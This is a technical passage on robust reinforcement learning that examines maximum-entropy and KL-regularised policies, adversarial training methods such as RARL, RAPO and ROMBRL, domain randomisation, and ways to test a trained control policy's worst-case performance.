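*Maximum entropy reinforcement learning* (MaxEnt RL) adds a reward for randomness to the training objective:

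$$J(\pi;P,r)=\mathbb E_{\pi,P}\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(s_t,a_t)+\alpha\,\mathcal H\big(\pi(\cdot|s_t)\big)\Big],\qquad \mathcal H(\pi)=-\sum_a\pi(a)\ln\pi(a)$$

Here T is the number of steps, and the weight α sets how much reward the learner will give up for randomness. Entropy is 0 when the policy always takes the same action and ln A when it takes A actions equally often (1.61 for five actions).

For a single decision, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to exp(Q/α). This probability is never zero, but it can be too small to be useful. Under the courier's nominal model, the short route is worth 9.5 and the long route 8. With α = 1, she takes the long route on 18 percent of trips. The share falls to 0.06 percent with α = 0.2, and to about one trip in ten trillion with α = 0.05.

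*On the Global Convergence Rates of Softmax Policy Gradient Methods* (2020) proves that softmax training with an entropy bonus and exact gradients doesn't drive any action's probability to zero. The bonus for an action grows with −ln π(a|s), which increases without limit as the probability approaches zero. At a low enough probability, the bonus outweighs any possible disadvantage and the action's score stops falling. With five actions, rewards between 0 and 1, a discount factor of 0.9 and α = 0.2, the proof guarantees this only once the probability has fallen to about 2 × 10⁻²⁹.

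When the learner estimates gradients from samples, the guarantee also depends on the policy it starts from. *Beyond Exact Gradients* (2021) proves that if the learner starts close enough to the best entropy-regularised policy, every action's probability is likely to stay above a chosen fraction of the smallest action probability in that policy. The allowed starting distance shrinks exponentially as the effective horizon gets longer or the entropy weight gets smaller.

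Raising the entropy weight α doesn't produce the robust policy here. The courier takes the long route on fewer than half of her trips at any α, because its nominal value is lower. With a total variation radius of 0.2 and a long route that can't fail, choosing a route by coin toss guarantees 7.75, whereas always taking the long route guarantees 8.

### What the entropy bonus protects against

Researchers had often observed that MaxEnt policies withstand disturbances, and Eysenbach and Levine (2021) set out to prove it in *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*. Their first theorem concerns an adversary that changes rewards. It assumes that α = 1, that all rewards are finite, and that the policy has full support, which keeps ln π(a|s) finite. The MaxEnt objective then equals the policy's ordinary total reward under the worst rewards in a certain set. Those worst rewards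 are r(s,a) − ln π(a|s).

With a finite number of actions, −ln π(a|s) is never negative, so these "worst" rewards are at least as high as the original ones. Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025), in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning*, add constants that make the comparison more natural. For a single decision, if the adversary has a budget ε, the worst-case reward is

$$\mathbb E_\pi[r]-\alpha\big(\ln A-\mathcal H(\pi)\big)-\varepsilon$$

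With ε = 0, the adversary can lower one action's reward only by raising another's. For the courier with α = 1, this gives:

| Policy | Nominal reward | Worst-case reward |
|---|---|---|
| Always short | 9.50 | 8.81 |
| Short 82%, long 18% | 9.23 | 9.01 |
| Coin toss | 8.75 | 8.75 |

The second row shows the MaxEnt policy. Against it, the adversary takes 0.49 from the short route and adds 1.01 to the long one, which makes both worth 9.01. It can't take more than α ln A, here 0.69, from any action. The total variation adversary with radius 0.2 takes 2 from the short route and adds nothing to the long one, so the entropy bonus protects against a much weaker adversary.

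For changes in the dynamics, Eysenbach and Levine have the learner train on a different, *pessimistic* reward, which requires the original rewards to be positive:

$$\bar r(s,a)=\frac1T\ln r(s,a)+\mathcal H\big(P(\cdot|s,a)\big)$$

The logarithm makes a drop from 10 to 1 count as much as a drop from 100 to 10, so the learner gains less from pursuing very high rewards. The second term favours places where the next state is already unpredictable, which Eysenbach and Levine expect to be harder for an adversary to exploit. An engineer needs a model of the dynamics to compute this term, unless the randomness is the same everywhere, in which case she can leave it out. The theorem states, again with α = 1, that

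$$\min_{\tilde P\in\tilde{\mathcal P}(\pi)}J(\pi;\tilde P,r)\;\ge\;\exp\big(J(\pi;P,\bar r)+\ln T\big)$$

The set on the left contains models whose divergence from the nominal one is at most ε on average over an episode. The adversary can use this budget, ε, for a few large changes or many small ones, and making a likely transition unlikely uses a lot of it. Eysenbach and Levine also prove that ε is at least the policy's total entropy. Over 50 steps, this lower bound is about 80 for a policy that chooses evenly among five actions, and about 11 for one that takes one action 96 percent of the time and each of the others 1 percent. They conclude that a larger entropy weight makes the policy robust to more models.

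The bound needs a correction before it can be used as a guarantee. Its proof replaces the limit on the adversary with a penalty and omits a term, −ε, that belongs inside the exponential. Suppose an episode has one step, always gives a reward of 1 and can lead to only one next state. A policy that picks between two actions by tossing a coin gets a reward of 1, or 1.69 with the entropy bonus, but the formula gives a lower bound of 2. Here ε is ln 2, and subtracting it inside the exponential gives the correct bound of 1. Ashlag and colleagues include this term in their bounds. Because ε contains the policy's entropy, subtracting it cancels the entropy bonus. The theorem therefore covers a larger set of models when the policy is more random, but the entropy doesn't raise the reward guaranteed over that set.

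In Eysenbach and Levine's example with continuous states, the adversary has to make the next state more variable than it was in training, so the set of allowed environments, unusually, doesn't contain the unchanged one. They also warn that MaxEnt policies may not be robust to KL sets.

For changes in the rewards, their appendix reports that a larger α shrinks the set, whereas Ashlag and colleagues find that their sets grow with α. The added constant explains the difference. Without it, the set moves away from the original rewards as α increases.

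### Tests with obstacles and moved targets

Eysenbach and Levine's experiments are a better reason to use MaxEnt than the bound is. In one experiment, they trained two policies to push a puck to a goal with a robot arm. The MaxEnt policy had an entropy weight of 0.01, and the other had a weight of 0.00001, which is close to standard training. They then put an obstacle across the usual path. The standard policy always took the same route and almost always hit the obstacle, while the MaxEnt policy used many routes and often got past it.

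They also knocked the puck out of place after 20 steps. Policies trained with various entropy weights all did well without the disturbance, but only the one with the largest weight could handle the larger displacements. Whether a weight is large depends on the scale of the rewards. The weight was 0.01 for the obstacle test and 10 for a task in which the robot pressed a button. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the weight α must also be multiplied by ten to get the same policy.

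The test closest to a worst case used a robot that inserts a peg into a hole. Eysenbach and Levine searched for the hole positions at which the MaxEnt policy and the standard policy each did worst. In an article also titled *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems*, Eysenbach (2021) reports that both policies always succeeded when the hole moved by up to 1 centimetre. At up to 2 centimetres, the MaxEnt policy succeeded in 95 percent of trials and the standard policy almost never did. Neither could handle larger shifts.

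Adding random noise to a standard policy doesn't have the same effect as MaxEnt training. In a navigation task with costly areas near the start, the MaxEnt policy acted almost deterministically until it had passed them, then more randomly. It often got around a new obstacle later on the route. A standard policy with added noise could also get around the obstacle, but it strayed into the costly areas.

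Eysenbach and Levine compared MaxEnt with two purpose-built robust methods on simulated robots whose mass differed from training. With a large entropy weight, MaxEnt was at least competitive with both methods across five training runs. When they gave the robust methods larger networks, one of them did best on a hopping robot when its mass was high. They don't claim that MaxEnt outperforms purpose-built methods, and recommend it for its simplicity.

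Another experiment provides weaker evidence. MaxEnt obtained the highest reward on four control tasks under the worst-case formula r(s,a) − ln π(a|s). The average of that formula is the MaxEnt objective, so the result mainly shows that training optimised its own objective.

### Spreading visits across several routes

A policy can choose its actions very randomly and still follow one main route. Suppose a robot can reach its goal through a wide corridor or a narrow one. Both take ten steps and earn the same reward, but the wide corridor has two lanes, and the robot can choose either at every step. There are 2¹⁰ = 1,024 paths through the wide corridor and one through the narrow, and MaxEnt makes all 1,025 equally likely. The robot therefore takes the narrow corridor about once in a thousand trips, and almost every trip fails if something blocks the wide one.

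*State entropy* measures how evenly the policy spreads its time over states rather than actions. The wide corridor has 20 cells and the narrow one has 10, so a robot that spreads its time evenly over all 30 takes the narrow corridor on a third of its trips. If the wide corridor is blocked, the robot still reaches the goal on that third of its trips.

Ashlag and colleagues show that state entropy, like policy entropy, corresponds to an adversary that changes rewards. With policy entropy, the adversary lowers the reward of the actions the policy takes most often in each state. With state entropy, it lowers the reward in the states the policy visits most often, so it uses information about the whole route. When α is close to zero, the adversary can lower the reward in each state by at most ε. As α grows, only the average reduction over all states has to stay below ε, so the adversary can make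 large reductions in a few states.

They tested the difference on an 8-by-8 grid, where an agent learned to travel from one corner to the opposite one. For each kind of entropy, they used the largest weight that lowered performance in the training environment by less than 5 percent. They ran every policy for 200 episodes in each changed grid and repeated the training 25 times:

| Change after training | Result |
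|---|---|
| A long wall across the grid | State entropy clearly best |
| Seven scattered blocks | Both kinds helped, policy entropy slightly more |
| Goal moved to a random cell | Policy entropy helped, state entropy helped more |

State entropy also did substantially better with an obstacle in the puck-pushing task. Success improved as the entropy weight increased, then levelled off. Entropy in that task was measured over the puck's position alone, which suits an obstacle in the puck's path, but an engineer who expects a different fault would have to choose different features.

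The agents trained with a state-entropy bonus also had a small policy-entropy bonus because training was unstable without it. To separate the two effects, Ashlag and colleagues trained one policy with both bonuses, then continued training it for 2 million steps with the state-entropy bonus alone. Its policy entropy fell substantially, but it kept its reward and robustness. The variety of routes therefore probably accounts for most of the benefit in that task.

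For changed dynamics, they prove a lower bound on the worst-case reward, but also show that no bonus or penalty that depends only on the policy and the nominal dynamics can reproduce the worst case exactly. If every state has the same reward, changing the dynamics can't change the average reward, so an exact correction has to be zero. Because the correction doesn't depend on the rewards, it has to be zero in every other problem too. An exact correction therefore has to use the rewards or the values, as the inner minimum of the robust Bellman equation does. The proof doesn't rule out a useful lower bound or good results in practice.

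Entropy can also make rare losses much worse. Suppose a safe action gives a reward of 10, and a gamble gives 20 with probability 0.99 and −990 with probability 0.01. The gamble's average reward is 9.9, so a planner that maximizes average reward takes the safe action. A MaxEnt policy with α = 1 gambles 47.5 percent of the time because the two averages differ by only 0.1. The average reward over the worst 1 percent of episodes then falls from 10 to −465. Ashlag and colleagues prove that this loss can be arbitrarily large at any positive entropy weight, for state entropy as well as policy entropy. The loss comes from randomness in the environment and occurs even when the model is correct.

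State entropy is also harder to estimate than policy entropy. The learner can compute policy entropy directly from its action probabilities in each state, but it needs many *rollouts* (complete runs of the policy) to estimate how widely its visits are spread across states. If the state has six continuous dimensions, halving the error takes about 64 times as many rollouts, compared with four times for the expected reward.

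With too few rollouts, the bonus can favour the wrong behaviour. A learner that measures entropy on one rollout at a time gets the highest score by always following the longest path through as many states as possible. When Ashlag and colleagues used groups of four rollouts in the pushing task, state entropy no longer clearly outperformed policy entropy. Performance in the training environment barely changed, so an engineer would find the problem only by testing the policy in altered environments.

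### Staying close to a reference policy

Instead of rewarding randomness in general, a learner can pay a penalty for moving away from a *reference policy* π₀, which might come from human demonstrations or an earlier stage of training. If the penalty is α for each unit of KL divergence from π₀, the best policy for a single decision is

$$\pi(a|s)\;\propto\;\pi_0(a|s)\,\exp\big(Q(s,a)/\alpha\big)$$

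Suppose π₀ takes an action 1 percent of the time, the action is worth 1 more than every alternative, and α is 0.2. The exponential multiplies the action's odds by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability to 60 percent. If π₀ never takes the action, its probability stays at zero whatever it is worth. A reference policy can therefore keep a rare action available, but it can't add one it lacks, so a human driver who has never skidded is a poor source of a reference policy for skids.

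If π₀ chooses uniformly among all actions, the KL penalty equals ln A minus the policy's entropy, so the method is the same as MaxEnt. An engineer can also mix a small uniform component into a more informative reference. With five actions, a 5 percent uniform component gives each action a reference probability of at least 1 percent. This matches the floor, but the learner can go below 1 percent for an action it estimates to be worse. If the irreversible action has a reference probability of 1 percent and is worth 1 less than the others, its probability falls to 0.007 percent when α = 0.2. The chance of taking it at least once in 50 steps falls from 39.5 percent to about 0.3 percent. This works only if the learner has a reasonable estimate of the action's value, which it can get from a simulator.

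The effect of a reference policy also depends on whether it stays fixed. In the mirror-descent method that Ju and Lan use, each update penalises departures from the previous policy, so the reference moves with the learner. If an action is worth 1 less than its alternative and each update multiplies its odds by e^(−0.5), 40 updates reduce the odds by a factor of about 500 million. If the action then becomes worth 1 more than the alternative, the learner needs another 40 updates to restore the original odds, provided it still has accurate values for an action it almost never takes. A fixed reference prevents the reduction from accumulating like this.

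*Your Policy Regularizer is Secretly an Adversary* (2022) interprets these penalties as games against an adversary that changes rewards. With a KL penalty, the adversary lowers an action's reward by

$$\alpha\ln\frac{\pi(a|s)}{\pi_0(a|s)}$$

when the learner uses the action more than the reference does, and raises it when the learner uses the action less. In the example where the better action rises to 60 percent, the adversary takes 0.82 from it and adds 0.18 to the others. The original difference was 1, so all the actions are now worth the same and the learner can't gain by changing its policy. The paper proves that the adversary's changes match the advantages in this way at the optimum for a wider family of penalties too.

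The reference policy therefore determines which reward changes the policy is protected against. The adversary can lower an action's reward by up to α ln(1/π₀(a|s)), which is 0.92 for an action with a reference probability of 1 percent and α = 0.2. This limit rises as the action becomes rarer in the reference, and there is no limit when the reference probability is zero. That makes sense if the engineer distrusts reward estimates for unfamiliar actions, but it is the wrong kind of caution if the reference omits a hedge because the people who produced it never experienced a crisis.

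### When a policy needs full support

Full support is most useful while an on-policy learner is still finding out what its actions do. It matters less when the data come from a simulator or a separate exploratory policy, or when optimism bonuses guide exploration, as in OPROVI-TV.

After learning, a deterministic policy is enough for an ordinary problem with a known model, and for a robust one in which the adversary chooses separately for each state and action. The policy may have to randomise if the adversary must commit before seeing the action, as with the blocked radio channel. Even then, the policy needs only the actions in the best mixture, and an entropy bonus may give them the wrong proportions. The operator with a storm-resistant backup should use it for half her messages, but MaxEnt with α = 1, trained on the calm forecast, would use it for about one in 3,000. She should calculate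 the mixture from the robust problem instead.

Eysenbach and Levine (2019), in *If MaxEnt RL is the Answer, What is the Question?*, describe another use of randomness, when the agent doesn't know its goal. Suppose a cookie is in the left jar with probability 0.9 and in the right jar otherwise. A policy without memory that always looks left never finds the cookie if it is in the right jar. The best policy without memory chooses each jar with probability proportional to the square root of the chance that the jar holds the cookie. It looks left 75 percent of the time and needs 1.6 attempts on average. A policy that remembers one failure can look left first and then right, which needs no randomness and takes 1.1 attempts on average.

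The obstacle tests partly resemble the cookie problem, because the robot had not learned to respond to the obstacle and got past it by sometimes choosing another route. Eysenbach and Levine note that many MaxEnt papers evaluate a deterministic version of the trained policy. Making the puck-pushing policy deterministic restricts it to one route again and probably removes the protection that the random version had. An engineer who does this before deployment has to repeat the robustness tests on the deterministic policy.

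## Training against a learned adversary and testing the result

A walking robot has too many states for a planner to work out the worst transition probabilities in each one. Engineers instead train a second neural network as the adversary. The policy learns to earn reward while the adversary learns to reduce it by interfering with the robot or its simulator. Both learn by trial and error, so the adversary may not find the worst possible disturbance, and the policy prepares only for the worst one it has found.

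The survey *Trustworthy Reinforcement Learning Against Intrinsic Vulnerabilities* (2022) sorts learned adversaries by whether they disturb the policy's actions or the environment's transitions and rewards. An adversary might push a robot's foot, take over its motors, change its mass and the friction of the floor, or alter a model of the world learned from data. The changes the adversary may make and their maximum size replace the uncertainty set and its radius.

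### The alternating loop

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, introduced one of the most popular methods of this kind, RARL. They treat errors in a simulator as extra forces. If the real floor has more friction than the simulated one, the effect on a robot resembles a push against its feet. They therefore expected a policy that withstands well-chosen pushes to withstand wrong friction values too. The method works as follows:

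1. Give both networks random parameters, and decide where the adversary may push and how hard.
2. Hold the adversary fixed. Run episodes in which, at every step, the policy moves the joints and the adversary applies a force. Update the policy to raise the total reward, and repeat for a set number of rounds.
3. Hold the policy fixed. Run new episodes and update the adversary in the same way, but with the sign of the reward reversed.
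4. Return to step 2 until training settles or the budget runs out, then keep the policy and discard the adversary.

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five simulated systems. For example, the adversary could push the foot of a one-legged hopping robot, or the torso and both feet of a running robot. For each system they trained 50 policies with RARL and 50 with the same learning algorithm but no adversary. They report that the RARL policies had a higher average reward on four of the systems even without disturbances, while both methods did equally well on the fifth, which was easy. The best single policies were closer, with RARL's scoring 5,854 against 5,418 on a two-legged walker and 3,590 against 3,614 on the hopping robot. When they changed the friction after training, the ordinary policies' reward fell significantly, while the RARL policies' reward fell less.

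The adversary learned forces that made physical sense. In one task, a cart has to balance an upright pole. When the cart was moving fast, the adversary pushed the pole in the direction of travel, so the cart had to go even faster to stay under it and could run out of track. A push the other way would have done less harm, because the cart could have slowed down.

### Taking over the robot's actions

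*Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (Tessler, Efroni and Mannor, 2019) instead lets the adversary interfere with the actions. In the first design, the adversary chooses the action with probability α and the policy chooses it otherwise, which resembles an occasional sudden shove. In the second, the robot always carries out (1 − α) times the policy's action plus α times the adversary's, which resembles a constant opposing force, such as extra weight.

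They prove that the first design is an ordinary robust problem with a rectangular uncertainty set, and that some optimal policy needs no randomness. The set is like a contamination set, except that the arbitrary part must be a next-state distribution the robot's own actions could produce. The adversary therefore can't extend the transition support beyond what those actions allow. In the two-state example of Lu and colleagues, no action leads from the good state to the bad one, so an adversary that takes over the actions can't cause that transition, whatever α is. An adversary that pushes the robot from outside can sometimes put it in positions its own motors would never reach.

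When the agent's action is blended with the adversary's, the agent may need to act randomly to get the best worst-case result. Suppose a robot on a track from −1 to 1 ends up halfway between the point it chooses and the point the adversary chooses, and its reward is its distance from the centre. If the robot always chooses the same point, the adversary chooses the opposite one and the reward is zero. If the robot instead picks one of the two ends by tossing a coin, its average reward is 0.5, whatever point the adversary chose before the toss.

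Tessler and colleagues tuned both designs on the hopping robot, with five training runs for each combination of settings. They chose α = 0.1 and, for the first design, updated the policy ten times per adversary update. Both designs then did better than an ordinary learner on most of the other simulated robots, with and without disturbances. The disturbances in these tests were changes in mass and random actions, so the results don't measure the worst case.

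In the first design, the adversary also helped the policy explore. Policies trained with the adversary as their only source of random actions still did better than the ordinary learner. The first design lost its advantage when only the policy acted during training and the learner just calculated what the adversary would have done, while the blended design kept most of its advantage. Takeovers therefore seem to improve data coverage as well as the training objective, because they bring the robot into states it would otherwise rarely visit.

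### Randomising the simulator

*Domain randomisation* is a simpler method that uses no adversary. Each training episode uses a simulator with randomly drawn settings, such as mass and friction, and the policy learns to maximise its average reward over them. A policy with a high average can still fail in some simulators. Suppose one policy scores 100 in nine simulators and 0 in a tenth, and another scores 80 in all ten. Domain randomisation would select the first because its average is 90, while a robust planner would select the second because its worst score is 80 rather than 0.

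Zouitine and colleagues tested IWOCS, their method of solving a series of ordinary problems, on an 11-task benchmark that compares the two approaches over a grid of simulator settings. The scores below are averages over the tasks, with ordinary training at 0 in both columns. The results for the first three methods come from earlier work by Tanabe and colleagues.

| Method | Worst combination | Average over combinations |
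|---|---|---|
| RARL | 0.0 | −1.71 |
| Domain randomisation | 0.70 | 1.21 |
| M2TD3 | 1.00 | 0.45 |
| IWOCS | 1.88 | 3.01 |

In the worst combination of simulator settings, RARL was on average no better than ordinary training, and over the whole grid it was much worse. Domain randomisation had a better worst case than RARL on ten of the 11 tasks, even though it doesn't train for the worst case. This may be partly because RARL's adversary applies forces, while the benchmark varies mass and friction. M2TD3's adversary sets mass and friction directly. Its value network takes the simulator settings as an input, so the adversary can use the slope of the predicted value to find settings that lower it. Domain randomisation still had a better worst case than M2TD3 on two tasks.

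The benchmark keeps the settings constant throughout an episode, so a policy can score well on it and still fail when conditions change mid-episode, for example, when a robot steps from carpet onto ice.

### Weighting the harder simulators

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, combine randomised simulators with a mathematical adversary. Their method, RAPO, keeps a collection of simulators with different settings and gives more weight to those in which the current policy does badly. If the policy has an estimated value of h_k in simulator k, and ρ(k) is that simulator's original share, its new share is

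$$w(k)\;\propto\;\rho(k)\,e^{-\beta h_k}$$

The method chooses β so that the new shares stay within a fixed limit on KL divergence from the original ones. Suppose a policy has a value of 90, 100 and 60 in three simulators that start with equal shares. With β = 0.05, their shares become 16, 10 and 74 percent. Domain randomisation would keep all three at a third, and a pure worst-case method would use only the last.

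RAPO also guards against unfavorable transitions at each step. It draws several possible next states from the simulators and applies the KL dual formula to their values, which gives a lower target for the policy to learn from. The formula has a dual variable that must be set correctly for each state and action. A second network predicts this variable, and a short numerical search corrects the prediction to fit the KL limit. Kim and Sreenath prove that a small error in the variable causes a much smaller error in the target, because the target's error scales with the square of the variable's error.

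The RAPO paper also argues that the dual formula avoids the blind spots of methods that test a finite list of models. The formula does cover weightings that such a list would miss, but a KL adversary can only change the probabilities of next states that some simulator in the collection has produced. If none of the simulators lets the robot slip, RAPO doesn't prepare the policy for slipping. In the published pseudocode, the policy also gathers its experience in the nominal environment, and the other simulators supply only single steps. The policy therefore learns to avoid moves that might go wrong, but it gets little practice at recovering when they do.

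Kim and Sreenath tested RAPO on a simulated two-legged walker, with five training runs for each setting. They scaled its mass, inertia, friction and motor strength one at a time by factors of 0.5 to 1.5, while training had covered 0.8 to 1.2. Ordinary policies collapsed outside the training range, domain randomisation delayed the decline and RARL was unstable. RAPO's reward fell only modestly. Reward outside the training range fell most steeply when they switched off both the weighting and the stepwise adversary, leaving domain randomisation.

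In the second task, a drone had to carry a weight on a flexible cable along a set path. Training used weights up to 0.25 kg and cables up to half a metre long. The harder test used a 0.5 kg weight and a one-metre cable, with random gusts up to twice as strong. EPOpt, one of the methods compared, trains on the share of randomly drawn simulators in which the policy performs worst.

| Method | Crashes in harder test | Error in harder test (cm) | Error within training range (cm) |
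|---|---|---|---|
| RAPO | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| Domain randomisation | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| Ordinary training | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |

RAPO's lead in accuracy is large, and probably larger than it looks, because the errors leave out episodes that ended in a crash. The crash rates are less certain. Kim and Sreenath say these rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can't give a rate of 12 or 16 percent, so it isn't clear how many flights each figure represents. If RAPO did fly 20 times without a crash, its true crash rate could still be as high as 14 percent at 95 percent confidence, which is above the figure for domain randomisation. RAPO also needs more computation for each update than ordinary training because it runs several simulators.

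### Altering a learned world model

An offline learner has no simulator to disturb, but it can build one from its records. Chen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Policy-Driven World Model Adaptation for Robust Offline Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, train such a *world model* and then let it act as the adversary. Their method, ROMBRL, changes the world model to lower the policy's reward while the policy learns to raise it. With θ for the policy's parameters, φ for the world model's and φ̄ for the version that best fits the data, the problem is

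$$\max_{\theta}\;\min_{\phi}\;J(\theta,\phi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_{(s,a)\sim\text{data}}\Big[D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(P_{\bar\phi}(\cdot|s,a),\,P_{\phi}(\cdot|s,a)\big)\Big]\le\varepsilon$$

The adversary's model comes second in this divergence, whereas it came first in the KL sets described earlier. With this order, the adversary can add new next states but can't remove existing ones. If the July driver's records always lead home, the divergence to a model with skid probability x is −ln(1 − x), so a limit of 0.1 allows a skid probability of about 0.095. The order matters less in practice, because the world models that Chen and colleagues use are bell curves, which give every next state some probability.

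The limit applies to the average over the recorded states and actions, so it doesn't restrict the model's predictions for actions that never appear in the data. As with P2MPO, this favors policies that avoid such actions.

An earlier method called RAMBO also trains a world model against the policy, but it updates the two in turn and treats each as fixed while the other learns. In ROMBRL, the policy's update includes an estimate of how the world model will respond:

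$$\frac{dJ}{d\theta}=\frac{\partial J}{\partial\theta}+\left(\frac{d\phi}{d\theta}\right)^{\!\top}\frac{\partial J}{\partial\phi}$$

The first term is the ordinary gradient with the model held fixed, and the second is the correction. If the world model were exactly the worst one within the limit, the correction would normally be zero, so Li and colleagues could use the ordinary gradient in the worst model. The correction can help when the model is not yet the worst one for the current policy. On the one task where Chen and colleagues compared update rules, alternating policy and model updates gave the lowest reward. A correction that ignored the limit on the model did slightly better, and the full correction, which accounts for the limit, did much better.

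They tested ROMBRL on 12 standard tasks with three simulated robots, on a scale where a random policy scores about 0 and an expert about 100. During testing they added random noise equal to 5 percent of each change in the robot's state. ROMBRL averaged 77.7 over three training runs, and the next best method, MOBILE, averaged 70.7. Nine of the tasks also have published results without noise:

| Method | Without noise | With noise |
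|---|---|---|
| ROMBRL | 92.8 | 93.4 |
| MOBILE | 95.9 | 85.3 |
| RAMBO | 82.7 | 66.0 |

ROMBRL scored slightly below MOBILE in the normal environment and well above it in the noisy one. It also had the smallest average tracking error on three nuclear fusion tasks, where the policy keeps a hot gas close to a target condition in a learned simulator. Its average error was 47.1, compared with 68.3 for the next best method and 167.6 for RAMBO.

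The noise in the environments that Chen and colleagues call adversarial is random, so it doesn't target the policy's weak points. Their theorem, which assumes that the true model lies within the limit, bounds how far the policy falls short in the environment that produced the data, but not in a changed one.

### How training goes wrong

An adversary can be too strong for the policy to learn anything. Pinto and colleagues note that a large enough force always prevents the robot from succeeding, and that forces well below that level can make training unstable. Tessler and colleagues suspect their adversary was too strong on the pole-balancing task, where their first design did worse than ordinary training, though they also suggest that settings tuned on the hopping robot may not have suited the task. When the adversary is too strong, the policy stays poor even in the undisturbed environment.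 An engineer can start with a weak adversary and strengthen it once the policy has learned the basic task.

The relative speed of the two learners also matters, but published results disagree on it. Performance got worse when Tessler and colleagues updated the adversary more often than the policy, although their theory for the first design predicts no difference. Chen and colleagues' method, by contrast, needs the world model to learn faster than the policy, because its update rule assumes that the model keeps up with the policy. A relative speed that works for one method may therefore not work for another.

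If the adversary is too weak, the method becomes ordinary training. If the adversary always makes the same move, the policy can learn to defend against that move alone, which is why Pinto and colleagues reject a fixed adversary. In both cases, the policy's reward looks good throughout training, then drops sharply when the engineer trains a new adversary against the policy.

The two learners can also cycle instead of settling on a solution. Suppose the radio operator and the jammer train in turn, each until it has the best reply to the other. The operator moves to the clear channel, the jammer blocks it, the operator moves back, and so on. Her reward alternates between 1 and 0, and whenever training stops she uses a single channel, so her worst-case reward is 0. Choosing the channel by coin toss would guarantee 0.5 on average. The engineer can detect cycling by saving old adversaries and running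 the latest policy against them, and can also use them in training. If the operator trains to raise the lower of her two scores against a jammer on each channel, she learns to toss a coin. Zouitine and colleagues mention a published method that uses a population of adversaries for the same purpose.

Some policies learn to be too cautious. Within the training range, EPOpt's drone followed its path less accurately than the ordinary one, with an error of 9.1 cm against 7.5 cm, but it did better in the harder test. That may be a reasonable trade-off. RARL's scores in the 11-task benchmark are harder to justify, because it lost average performance without improving the worst case. An engineer has to measure both average and worst-case performance to distinguish these outcomes.

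The hardest failure to notice is an adversary that never tries the disturbance that matters, because training looks the same as it would if the policy were robust. The adversary may be unable to cause that disturbance, as when it can push a foot but the real fault is a weak motor. It may also be able to cause it but never learn how. For example, a robot might fall only if the adversary pushes it the same way ten times in a row. An adversary that starts by choosing left or right at random succeeds about once in 500 attempts, and if shorter runs of pushes don't slow the robot down, it gets no reward for partial progress. The sparse rewards that make ordinary policies fragile can therefore make an adversary harmless.

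### Testing the finished policy

Because several of these failures don't show in the training reward, the engineer needs a separate test. The following order puts the broadest checks first:

1. Fix the policy exactly as it will run, including any randomness in its actions.
2. Measure its reward in the nominal environment.
3. Train several new adversaries against it from different random starts, and search the simulator's settings for the combination in which it does worst.
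4. Sweep each setting and the likely combinations, going beyond the range used in training.
5. Start episodes in states that the policy seldom reaches.
6. Remove rarely used actions one at a time, and repeat the earlier measurements.
7. Report the nominal and the worst scores together, with the spread over several training runs.

Pinto and colleagues carried out the first part of step 3 by freezing each policy and training a new adversary against it. RARL did better than ordinary training, but they point out that the test was easier for RARL because it had trained against similar adversaries. A fairer test would also include other kinds of disturbances.

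The search for the worst setting has to start again for every policy, because a new policy may be weakest in a different one. Zouitine and colleagues recorded the worst settings in ten runs of IWOCS with a humanoid robot learning to stand up. After training in the first policy's worst setting, the new policy had a different worst setting in six of the runs.

A search over many settings also tends to underestimate the worst score. Suppose a policy's true average score is 50 in each of 100 settings, and each measurement has a standard error of 2. The lowest of the 100 measurements will be about 45 by chance. The engineer should therefore run new episodes in the worst setting she finds and report the score from those episodes.

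Sweeping one setting at a time takes few simulators but can miss harmful combinations. Kim and Sreenath's sweep has 11 values for each of four settings, which makes 41 different simulators, while testing every combination would take 14,641. Pinto and colleagues varied mass and friction together, which is practical for two settings. With more settings, a search that concentrates on regions where the policy performs badly takes less computation than a full grid.

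Step 5 tests recovery. In the two-state example, the engineer can't tell from episodes that start in the good state which recovery action the policy would choose. If she starts 20 episodes in the bad state, she can expect about 16 recoveries with the better action and 6 with the worse one. For a robot, she might start with the body tilted, one motor off or the feet sliding. These tests need a simulator that can be set to any state. The engineer also has to think of the states herself, so the tests don't replace the search for a bad model.

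Removing an action shows how much the policy depends on it. Suppose the winter driver takes the pass, where the nominal model has her skidding on 5 percent of trips, and steers into the skid when it happens. If she can only brake, her expected reward on that route falls from −23 to −30 in the nominal model and from −50 to −120 in the bad model, where the skid probability is 0.5. Steering into the skid, which she rarely does in the nominal model, therefore adds ten times as much expected reward in the bad one.

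She can then plan again without the action to see whether the loss remains. If skid probabilities up to 0.5 are possible, she takes the valley road for a guaranteed −35 whether or not she can steer out of a skid. Her old policy depends on steering, but the best robust policy needs it only if the valley road is closed.

Each training run produces a different policy, so the spread over runs in the last step describes the method rather than any one policy. Pinto and colleagues used 50 runs, which is unusually many, and Chen and colleagues used three. An engineer deploying one policy has to test that policy, because it may perform badly even if the average over other runs is good.

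### Upper bounds from tests and lower bounds from sets

The robust value of a policy π is a minimum over the whole uncertainty set U, so the policy's value in any single model P′ that the engineer tests from the set can only match or exceed it:

$$\min_{P\in U}V^{\pi}_{P}\;\le\;V^{\pi}_{P'}$$

The worst score a tester finds is an upper bound on the robust value, apart from measurement error. A longer search can lower this bound, but failing to find a lower score doesn't prove that none exists.

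If the print shop owner always runs the press at full speed, her robust value is 71.9, which occurs with a breakdown probability of 0.2 and a repair probability of 0.4. If her test raises the breakdown probability to 0.2 but leaves the repair probability at its nominal 0.5, she measures 75.3. She may take that for the worst case, although it is 3.4 too high.

Solving the robust problem exactly gives her a lower bound of 71.9 on what she will earn, provided the real press behaves like one of the models in her set. If it breaks down with probability 0.4, running it at full speed is worth only 56.1. The calculation was correct, but her set left out the real press. Tests outside the set can reveal this risk, so the sweep should go beyond the training range. Their scores don't measure the robust value inside the set, since a model outside it can be worse than all the models in it.

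For policies trained with methods such as RARL, RAPO and ROMBRL, the engineer usually has only an upper bound on the worst-case reward. These methods approximate the inner minimum with neural networks and samples, so the lowest reward seen in training, like a test result, can be higher than the true worst case.
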